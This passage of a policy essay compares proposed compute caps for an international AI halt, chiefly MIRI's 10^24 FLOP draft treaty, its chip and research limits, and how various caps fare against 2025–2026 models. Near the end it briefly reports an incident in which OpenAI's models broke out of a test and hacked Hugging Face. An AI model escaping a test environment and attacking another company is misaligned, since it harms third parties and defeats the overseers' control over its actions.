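- Anyone planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must declare it and get approval first.

To get approval, a developer would have to show the coalition's technical body all its training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and agree in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, like those in the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, though either country could veto them. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers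 could train without telling anyone.

People could keep using every model that existed when the treaty came into force. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so no government could recall those. The post-training limit is only meant to prevent large modifications. Miotti's 2023 draft has the same cap but would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

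Scher and colleagues also count more carefully than Miotti did. They count the operations actually performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer would gain no extra operations by switching to numbers shorter than 16 bits. DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit pre-training would count in full, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run in 32-bit arithmetic would count double.

The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, states could respond with sanctions and, if everything else failed, with narrow cyber or military operations. A company that repeated DeepSeek-V3's training run without permission would be treated this way, although V3 itself would remain legal. These are severe consequences for exceeding a limit that MIRI calls a guess.

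MIRI kept the same three limits in its May summary. In July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper under the same title in a conference's proceedings, and still described the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today". By then, eight months had passed since the November version. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of a given size could do about twice as much in July as in November. If they improve 16-fold a year, the lowest rate in MIRI's study, it could do about six times as much.

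### The reasons for 10^24

MIRI wants people to have the most advanced AI they can without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. MIRI therefore calls its cap a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins. Nobody would be watching runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that secret research would not make that amount enough to train one.

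Existing models may already be close to dangerous abilities. When MIRI was writing, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotal evidence also suggested that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI is especially worried about automated research because a research ban would be harder to verify if many people had such a system. These are reasons not to set the cap far above the largest existing runs, but they don't show that it should be far below them, since MIRI also believes the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

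MIRI next argues from caution, comparing the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who ought to brake. The comparison supports stopping at the present level, but MIRI needs a further argument for its cap, which is 64 times lower than GPT-4.5's estimated compute.

One reason to set the limit below existing models is the delay before the treaty takes effect. MIRI expects this to take one to two years, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it does now. Suppose the aim were to prevent any new model from being better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold each year, the cap would have to be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. If it fell 16-fold each year, the cap would have to be about 2.5 × 10^23. MIRI's number lies between the two. MIRI doesn't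 make this calculation, but it is probably the closest its reasons come to a derivation of the limit.

A higher cap, however, would be easier to monitor. An inspector is much more likely to notice 100,000 chips doing a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips doing one of 10^24. MIRI gave this advantage little weight. It relies partly on a separate limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters, because a cluster of that size would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calls a run that long unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

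The limits also shouldn't interfere with ordinary computing or catch people who break them by mistake. This affects the declaration level more than the cap. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which no hobbyist would do by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

MIRI notes that someone worried about job losses might want no new model to be better than the existing ones, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI itself only wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes these lie well above the present frontier, but it doesn't know how far above, so it recommends staying below the frontier. People with either aim could support the same cap for now, but they would disagree about raising it if researchers showed that somewhat larger models were safe.

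MIRI says that it and its co-authors "aren't tied to these specific thresholds", which are its current best guess. Scher and colleagues expect that negotiators would have to study and revise the draft's numbers.

### Writing the margin as a formula

A drafter can express a safety margin of this kind as a formula:

cap = D ÷ (g^t × k)

D is a low estimate of the compute that a dangerous system would need today. Methods improve by a factor of g each year, and t is the number of years until somebody revises the cap. The last factor, k, covers gains that neither the compute count nor g includes, such as those from longer answers when the model runs.

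Take D = 10^27 FLOP, two years until revision and a tenfold allowance for uncounted gains:

at g = 3: 10^27 ÷ (3^2 × 10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

at g = 16: 10^27 ÷ (16^2 × 10) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is an illustration. MIRI did not derive its cap this way and gives no value for D, and the tenfold allowance is arbitrary. But the formula shows how much each assumption matters. The table keeps k at 10 and varies the other assumptions.

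| Low estimate of dangerous compute (D) | g = 3, one year | g = 3, two years | g = 16, one year | g = 16, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 |

The results differ by a factor of about 8,500, nearly as much as the highest and lowest caps that advocates have proposed. Raising the rate of progress, g, from 3 to 16 lowers a two-year cap 28-fold, which is more than a tenfold change in D would. A drafter could reduce the effect of g by revising the cap more often, but would still need a value for D.

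The formula can also be used to calculate D from a given cap. With two years until revision and a tenfold allowance, a cap of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to a D of 9 × 10^25 if methods improve threefold a year, which is only about 1.4 times GPT-4.5's compute. If methods improve 16-fold a year, D is 2.6 × 10^27, about 40 times GPT-4.5's compute. A supporter could defend the cap with either combination of D and rate of improvement. As with Aguirre's cap, the slower rate is probably the better guide to a system that nobody has built. In that case 10^24 is a very cautious cap, suited to someone who thinks the next large training run could be dangerous.

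### Whether uncertainty selects the number

Uncertainty is a good reason to have a margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. Someone as uncertain as MIRI could choose 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP and give the same reasons. Practical considerations narrow the choice, though settling on 10^24 is still a judgement. A cap of 10^23 would be very hard to enforce alongside the 16-chip limit, because a legal unmonitored cluster could reach it in about ten weeks. Under a cap of 10^25, after a two-year delay, developers could lawfully train models slightly better than GPT-4.5 if methods improve threefold a year, and far better ones if they improve 16-fold.

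MIRI has a better argument for erring toward a low cap than most advocates do, because its proposal lets people keep the existing models. If 10^24 is unnecessarily strict, the world loses new general models for a while but can still use GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the exemptions reduce the loss in fields such as medicine. The harm from an overly strict cap grows as the old models go out of date. It might be enormous after 20 years, but the coalition would have had that time to raise the limit. However, the same argument would support a cap lower than 10^24 if inspectors could enforce one.

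Scher and colleagues cite arms-control treaties as precedents for setting limits below what the parties already have. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. These treaties show that governments will sometimes accept strict numerical limits. But FLOP is only a proxy for what a model can do, whereas kilotons measure the explosion itself, and the naval powers knew what their warships could do.

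### Sixteen chips

The chip limit is meant to make the training cap enforceable. The draft requires states to place any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s in a facility that the coalition monitors. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or are in servers linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. Such links are rare outside data centres. An unmonitored building could hold two servers with eight H100s each, but not three.

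States would have 120 days to find these clusters and put them under supervision. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain private property. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. MIRI's *Summary* describes sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own.

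Scher and colleagues have since revised the draft to count memory as well as speed. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the total for 16 H100s, would need monitoring even if its chips were slow. Fourteen chips with 96 gigabytes each would therefore need monitoring. The change is meant to stop developers from spreading one training run over many small clusters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested a lower number in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They offered eight as an example of a safely low limit and did not calculate it. Scher and colleagues mention that the technical body might have to move the limit to eight H100s.

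The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each of the three training limits. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which give about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
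| 16 H100s | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

The 16-chip limit protects the 10^24 FLOP cap fairly well but does little to enforce the declaration level or the post-training allowance. Someone with 16 H100s at home could pass the declaration level in a week. In ten weeks they could use the whole post-training allowance on a model with public parameters, although a very large model might not fit in the chips' memory. Scher and colleagues accept that people could use undeclared chips to get past 10^22 FLOP, but think that reaching 10^24 would be "somewhat impractical".

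Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate hidden data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 H100s is probably not reliably enforceable. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap in 12 days. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

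Halving the chip limit to eight would double the time a legal cluster needs for a given training run, but it would not make a thousand hidden chips easier to find. The book's lower limit is therefore a smaller improvement than it seems, unless better methods have already made two-year runs on 16 chips dangerous.

### The cap without the research ban

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, so that a fixed cap does not weaken as algorithms improve. It also restricts research into training across scattered clusters and into better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list.

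The formula gives a rough idea of how much depends on these rules. Suppose again that D is 10^27 FLOP and k is 10, and that the treaty starts after two years of threefold improvement. A run of 10^24 FLOP will then be worth 9 × 10^24 in today's terms, so the margin that remains is:

10^27 ÷ (9 × 10^24 × 10) ≈ 11

The next table shows how long this elevenfold margin would last at different rates of improvement.

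| Yearly improvement after the treaty starts | Time until the margin runs out |
|---|---|
| 3 times, with no research ban | 2.2 years |
| 2 times | 3.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 6 years |
| 1.1 times | 25 years |

On these assumptions, without the ban, the cap would have to be lowered within about two years or it would fail. If methods had already been improving 16-fold per year before the treaty started, the margin would have run out before the first inspection.

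Reducing the cap each year would be a poor substitute for the research ban. The chip limit would have to fall with it, because otherwise a legal cluster could reach the lower cap too quickly. With threefold progress each year, the limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and a fifth of one H100 after four. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then inspectors would have to check ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be feasible and are certain that it would be undesirable.

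The draft also makes it hard to agree on a lasting reduction. The head of the technical body could lower the limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the change, so a government that benefited from a loose cap could keep it in place.

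Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden discoveries than about the average yearly rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. A comparable discovery would use up most of the elevenfold margin in the example, and the coalition might have little warning.

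DeepSeek-R1 shows why the approved list matters as well. The reasoning training that turned V3's base model into R1 took between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, which is within the draft's post-training limit, so the FLOP limits alone would not have stopped it. If a treaty had begun in 2024 without that kind of training on its approved list, inspectors could have refused permission. But DeepSeek has since published its method, and MIRI would let developers use algorithms that existed before the treaty. Owners of older models could then apply the method to them, so the best available models might well keep improving for some time after the halt began.

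It is hard to judge how well the ban would work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Researchers would also lose much of their funding, and most would obey the law. But the authors admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. In the table, improvement of 10 per cent a year gives 25 years, and 50 per cent gives six. A halt lasting decades would need either an almost completely effective ban or regular reductions in the cap as well.

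The research ban is therefore at least as important as the level of the cap. Raising the cap to 10^25 FLOP would use up about as much of the margin as two years of unrestricted research at the slower rate. Someone who supports the cap but rejects the research restrictions has to propose a replacement for them, and MIRI's reasons for choosing 10^24 don't provide one.

### Objections on LessWrong

MIRI also posted its explanation on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. One commenter pointed out that the cap is far below the levels in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, so policymakers might dismiss the proposal because current regulations don't treat models trained with that much compute as frontier models. The commenter suspected that lawmakers had set their levels based on political feasibility, not safety analysis. If governments then weakened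 those laws, the public might conclude that regulators didn't know what they were doing and ask for stricter rules.

An author replied that the post had concentrated on safety analysis and might be useful to current regulators as well as future treaty negotiators. That aim is reasonable, but regulators should be careful not to compare MIRI's ban with their own triggers. MIRI's nearest equivalent to a trigger is its declaration level of 10^22 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the European trigger. In the safety analysis, MIRI gives reasons for a low number and explains why nobody can calculate the right one.

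Another commenter thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. No agency could prevent training on that scale, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on preventing it. By Cotra's estimate of the brain's speed, a superintelligence trained with 10^20 FLOP would have to learn everything from the equivalent of a little over a day of brain computation, compared with 32 years for a person. That seems unlikely with anything like current methods. It is hard to rule out for methods not yet invented, and Scher and colleagues themselves argue that AI could learn from much less data, since people do.

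If 10^20 FLOP were enough, caps of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^27 would all fail, so this possibility gives a drafter no reason to prefer one over another. It matters more for deciding how much the plan should rely on tracking chips. Scher and colleagues concede that approaches other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would probably need far less compute, and that their agreement would fail if one of them succeeded. They would also let the coalition extend its research restrictions to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But people working on those approaches would not need a data centre, so inspectors would have to find them without tracking chips.

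## The proposed limits compared and checked against later models

MIRI's draft treaty appears to be the newest proposal with its own FLOP figure. Two other plans from 2025, a ban called the Compute Pause Button and a trigger called the conditional AI safety treaty, rely on a compute threshold but don't specify its level.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, describe a Compute Pause Button in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They want to temporarily halt all training above a threshold, and would enforce this by tracking chips from factory to buyer, restricting exports and building tamper-proof FLOP ceilings into the hardware. The only figures they mention, 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s, are examples of levels at which other proposals would start closer scrutiny, not their own cap.

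Al Ramiah and colleagues give more detail on how to move the threshold than on where it should start. An expert panel would meet regularly and look for models that match the performance of earlier ones with less training compute. If a new model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP matched an older 10^25 FLOP model, for example, the panel could divide the threshold by 2.5. The panel would compare models on a broad set of ability tests and add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This procedure keeps ability at whatever level the first threshold allowed, so a threshold that starts too high will stay too high.

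Scholefield and colleagues recommend the conditional treaty, under which training above their threshold would stay legal but developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and governance. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both. They would also test models during training, and states would have to pause any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. Unlike Miotti and Wasil's plan, this one has no exempt international laboratory.

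How strict this treaty would be depends on whether the institutes require proof that a model is safe or proof that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but accept that no test can yet certify a system as safe. An institute that took the requirement literally would stop every model above the threshold, making the trigger a hard cap. An institute that waited for proof of danger would stop very few. The researcher Righetti, whom they cite, wants tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial needs a model that is already capable enough to be worth testing.

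### The proposals side by side

The last column of the table divides the compute level of each ban by the estimated training compute of one of the largest models of the time. The models are GPT-4 for 2023 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP), Llama 3.1-405B for late 2024 (3.8 × 10^25), GPT-4.5 for early 2025 (6.4 × 10^25) and xAI's Grok 4 for November 2025 (5 × 10^26). Companies may have had larger models that nobody outside the company had estimated. A dash marks a detail that published accounts of the proposal don't specify.

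| Proposal | Date | Ban above | Lower tier | Method | What counts | Revision | Ban ÷ large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | March 2023 | GPT-4 | None | Anchor | "Power", undefined | None | 1 |
| Yudkowsky in *Time* | March 2023 | No number | None | None | Training compute | Only downwards | – |
| Bilge's treaty | 2023 | 2.5 × 10^25 (10^23 outside the joint laboratory) | – | Probably anchor | – | – | 1.2 (1/210) |
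| Trager and colleagues | 2023 | None | Licences at 10^24 | – | Training compute | – | – |
| *Taking control* | 2023 | 10^24, except MAGIC | None | Mainly anchor | Training compute | By MAGIC | 1/21 |
| Miotti's treaty | 2023 | 10^24 | Regulation from 10^21 | Not explained | 32-bit operations | Yearly conference | 1/21 |
| Frontier and Horizon rules | 2023 | No number | Supervision, no number | None | All earlier models and data, weighted | Daily rise, cuts by vote | – |
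| PauseAI | October 2024 | 10^25 | Approval from 10^9 parameters | Anchor | FLOP, parameters or expected ability | – | 1/4 |
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | Probably 10^27 | Probably 10^25 | – | Training compute | Comparison with remote workers | 26 |
| Aguirre, earlier version | Late 2024 | 10^26 | Reporting from 10^25 | Anchor | Training compute | By an agency | 2.6 |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | 10^27 | Reporting from 10^25 | Anchor, set above existing models | Everything that affects the output | By an agency | 16 |
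| Scholefield and colleagues | 2025 | None | Audits, no number | None | Institutes decide | By safety institutes | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | No number | – | None | Training compute | Expert panel with tests | – |
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | Approval from 10^22 | Safety margin | Pre-training and post-training | Technical body, subject to veto | 1/500 |

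Advocates who anchor the cap to existing models have proposed limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil used "ChatGPT" as their reference point, PauseAI used GPT-4, and Aguirre set a limit above the training compute of every model that existed. Anchoring leaves the drafter to choose which model to use and whether to set the limit above or below it.

Three groups of authors arrived at 10^24 FLOP by unrelated routes, but their agreement supports the number less than independent agreement normally would. Trager and colleagues wanted only to require licences at that level, and neither Miotti and Wasil's comparison with ChatGPT nor MIRI's caution gives much reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

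A fixed cap also becomes stricter as leading models use more compute. In 2023 a cap of 10^24 was about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and by November 2025 it was a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. The proposed caps range from 1/500 of a leading model's compute to 26 times as much as a leading model's, a 13,000-fold spread.

The drafters' aims explain little of the difference between the caps. PauseAI wants to stop any advance beyond GPT-4, whereas MIRI, Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* mainly aim to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's cap is ten times lower than PauseAI's, even though PauseAI's aim would seem to require the lowest cap, since a model only slightly better than GPT-4 would defeat it. The three plans aimed at preventing superintelligence have caps that differ by a factor of a thousand, and Miotti probably moved from 10^24 to 10^27 in about a year while fearing the same thing.

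The rest of each plan seems to matter more than the number. MIRI can set a low cap because people would keep their existing models, while Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* can set a high one because they add other rules. Combining the number from one plan with the politics of another may produce a rule that none of the drafters would defend.

### Which models the caps would have stopped

The next table shows which proposed caps each of eight models falls between, based on public estimates of training compute. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 leaves out other models that may have contributed to its training data. The estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, comes from Scher and colleagues, and the estimate for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI.

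| Model | Training compute | Highest cap that forbids it | Lowest cap that allows it | Downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 (Bilge, for companies) | 10^24 (Miotti, MIRI) | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 10^24 (Miotti, MIRI) | 10^25 (PauseAI) | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 (Miotti, MIRI) | 10^25 (PauseAI) | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 10^24 (Miotti, MIRI) | 10^25 (PauseAI) | Yes |
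| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 (PauseAI) | 2.5 × 10^25 (Bilge, joint laboratory) | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Bilge, joint laboratory) | 10^26 (Aguirre, 2024) | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Bilge, joint laboratory) | 10^26 (Aguirre, 2024) | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 (Aguirre, 2024) | 10^27 (Aguirre, 2025) | No |

Aguirre's 2025 cap would not have stopped any of these models. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used half the training compute the cap allows.

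Many useful models take between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues describe R1 and gpt-oss-120B as close to the 2025 frontier, though each used only a few times the 10^24 FLOP cap they propose. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it will be possible to train a model as good as gpt-oss-120B under that cap about a year and a half after the original. If it falls 16-fold a year, this will take seven months. Only a lower cap or a research ban like MIRI's would prevent this.

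There is much less evidence about dangerous abilities than about compute. The clearest case of a small model with such abilities is still the 2022 medicine-design model, which was probably small enough for all of these caps to allow.

The best recent evidence on models that anyone can download comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in October 2026 that they trail closed models by six to seven months on its index of cyber ability. The highest-scoring of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models had reached in about March or April. The index doesn't measure training compute, so the result doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 is above or below any of the caps. The lag does suggest how long a government has between a worrying result in a company's laboratory and the release of a comparable model that anyone can run on their own chips.

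That delay now matters because of GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cyber ability in the company's own safety framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of testers. If the lag of six to seven months holds, and if Epoch's index tracks the abilities that worried OpenAI, a downloadable model could match Astra by about April 2027. A cap adopted after that would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

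### What Astra and the Claude models used

Astra would be the obvious model to test the caps against, but OpenAI announced only its chip count, not a FLOP total. Axios reported that it was the company's largest training run, using more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. It must therefore have used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* had predicted this. Astra would thus have exceeded PauseAI's limit and every lower one.

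To test it against the higher caps, one needs the length of the run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts it at 90 to 120 days, without a source. If the chips were as fast as H100s and sustained 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 90 to 120 days × 30 to 50% ≈ 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP

The chips were probably newer. Those in Nvidia's GB200 racks, which Infobae assumes OpenAI's next cluster will use, are about 2.5 times as fast and would give 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. On these rough figures, Aguirre's cap of 10^26 would have forbidden Astra, and his cap of 10^27 might have.

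Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the result. According to Axios, Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. The compute behind those supervising models would therefore count toward Astra's total, and one large supervisor might be enough to take it past 10^27 FLOP.

Estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos are guesses of the same kind. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, speculated that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total chip supply. The post adds that reliable estimates for recent models are hard to find. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reached a similar figure by starting from the electricity an AI company could devote to one run in late 2025, about 300 megawatts, which is enough for 200,000 H100s. In 8-bit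 arithmetic these chips peak at 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so three months at 40 per cent utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic they would perform about half as many operations, which is under Aguirre's limit.

Anthropic has since said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and often "considerably less", according to a short LessWrong post from December 2026 (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, but that Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's strongest models, could have used more.

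This is the most useful number to appear in 2026 for choosing a cap, and it is evidence against the higher proposals. A government that had adopted Aguirre's 10^26 FLOP cap in late 2024, and never lowered it, would probably have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models. Some of those models may have learned from larger ones, though. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos. If so, it would have exceeded the cap only if the rule also counted the compute used to train Mythos.

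The figure also shows how far off a careful outside estimate can be. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, at least three times Anthropic's ceiling. Part of the gap may come from the number format, which Anthropic's statement leaves unclear. He now guesses that the models were trained on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, half his earlier number. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many H100s perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is below Anthropic's ceiling.

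backslashN thinks the news is bad for treaties that rely on monitoring chips. Plan A, one such proposal, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, reaches 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. A thousand would need about three years, or a little over one year if methods improved threefold before they started. Scher and colleagues think that agencies could probably find the first cluster and are unsure about the second. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A's authors had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

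Nesov is less pessimistic, arguing that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods make each operation three times as effective, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. This is a fair reply to the claim that chip monitoring has already failed, but it means accepting that the compute needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds within a year. It also doesn't help defend a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

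Training runs may also have stopped growing as fast as the trend suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that rate would put the largest run at 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, yet Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. Either companies have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to tell, or they have found ways to improve their models with less compute. Anthropic's statement makes the second explanation more plausible. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so training runs could not have kept growing fivefold a year for long without using an ever larger share of the chips.

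### Calls that name no number

The most widely supported calls of 2025 and 2026 do not name a compute limit. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for a ban on superintelligence without specifying how to achieve it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,290 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, partly in response to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *AI #179 Part 1*, the letter warns that companies are close to automating AI research and are moving faster than anyone can handle. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its signatories include Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, whose forecasts Miotti and Wasil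 had used to argue for a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The letter's wording suggests that it gives no number because choosing a limit is premature until the tools for limiting development exist. Scholefield and colleagues similarly describe how to calculate a threshold and where to set it as research priorities. Leaving out the number also makes the letter easier to sign, as it did for the earlier letter that asked for falling limits.

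Amodei's own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September 2026. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, none of which specifies an amount of compute.

A limit on the pace of growth would still require negotiators to agree on a starting level, a growth rate and a way to measure progress in algorithms, which are roughly the details that the Frontier and Horizon rules left unspecified in 2023. For example, if governments let the largest training run double each year, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would reach 10^27 FLOP after one year. With methods improving threefold a year, the effective compute of the best permitted model would grow sixfold annually, compared with 15-fold on the old trend. Negotiators would also need a rule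 for the computation AI systems use for research, which no limit on training covers.

So far the companies have applied the idea to themselves by delaying runs. Nesov links to a second part of Amodei's essay and says that Anthropic has put off a large pre-training run until January 2027. He guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which would exceed every numerical cap in the table.
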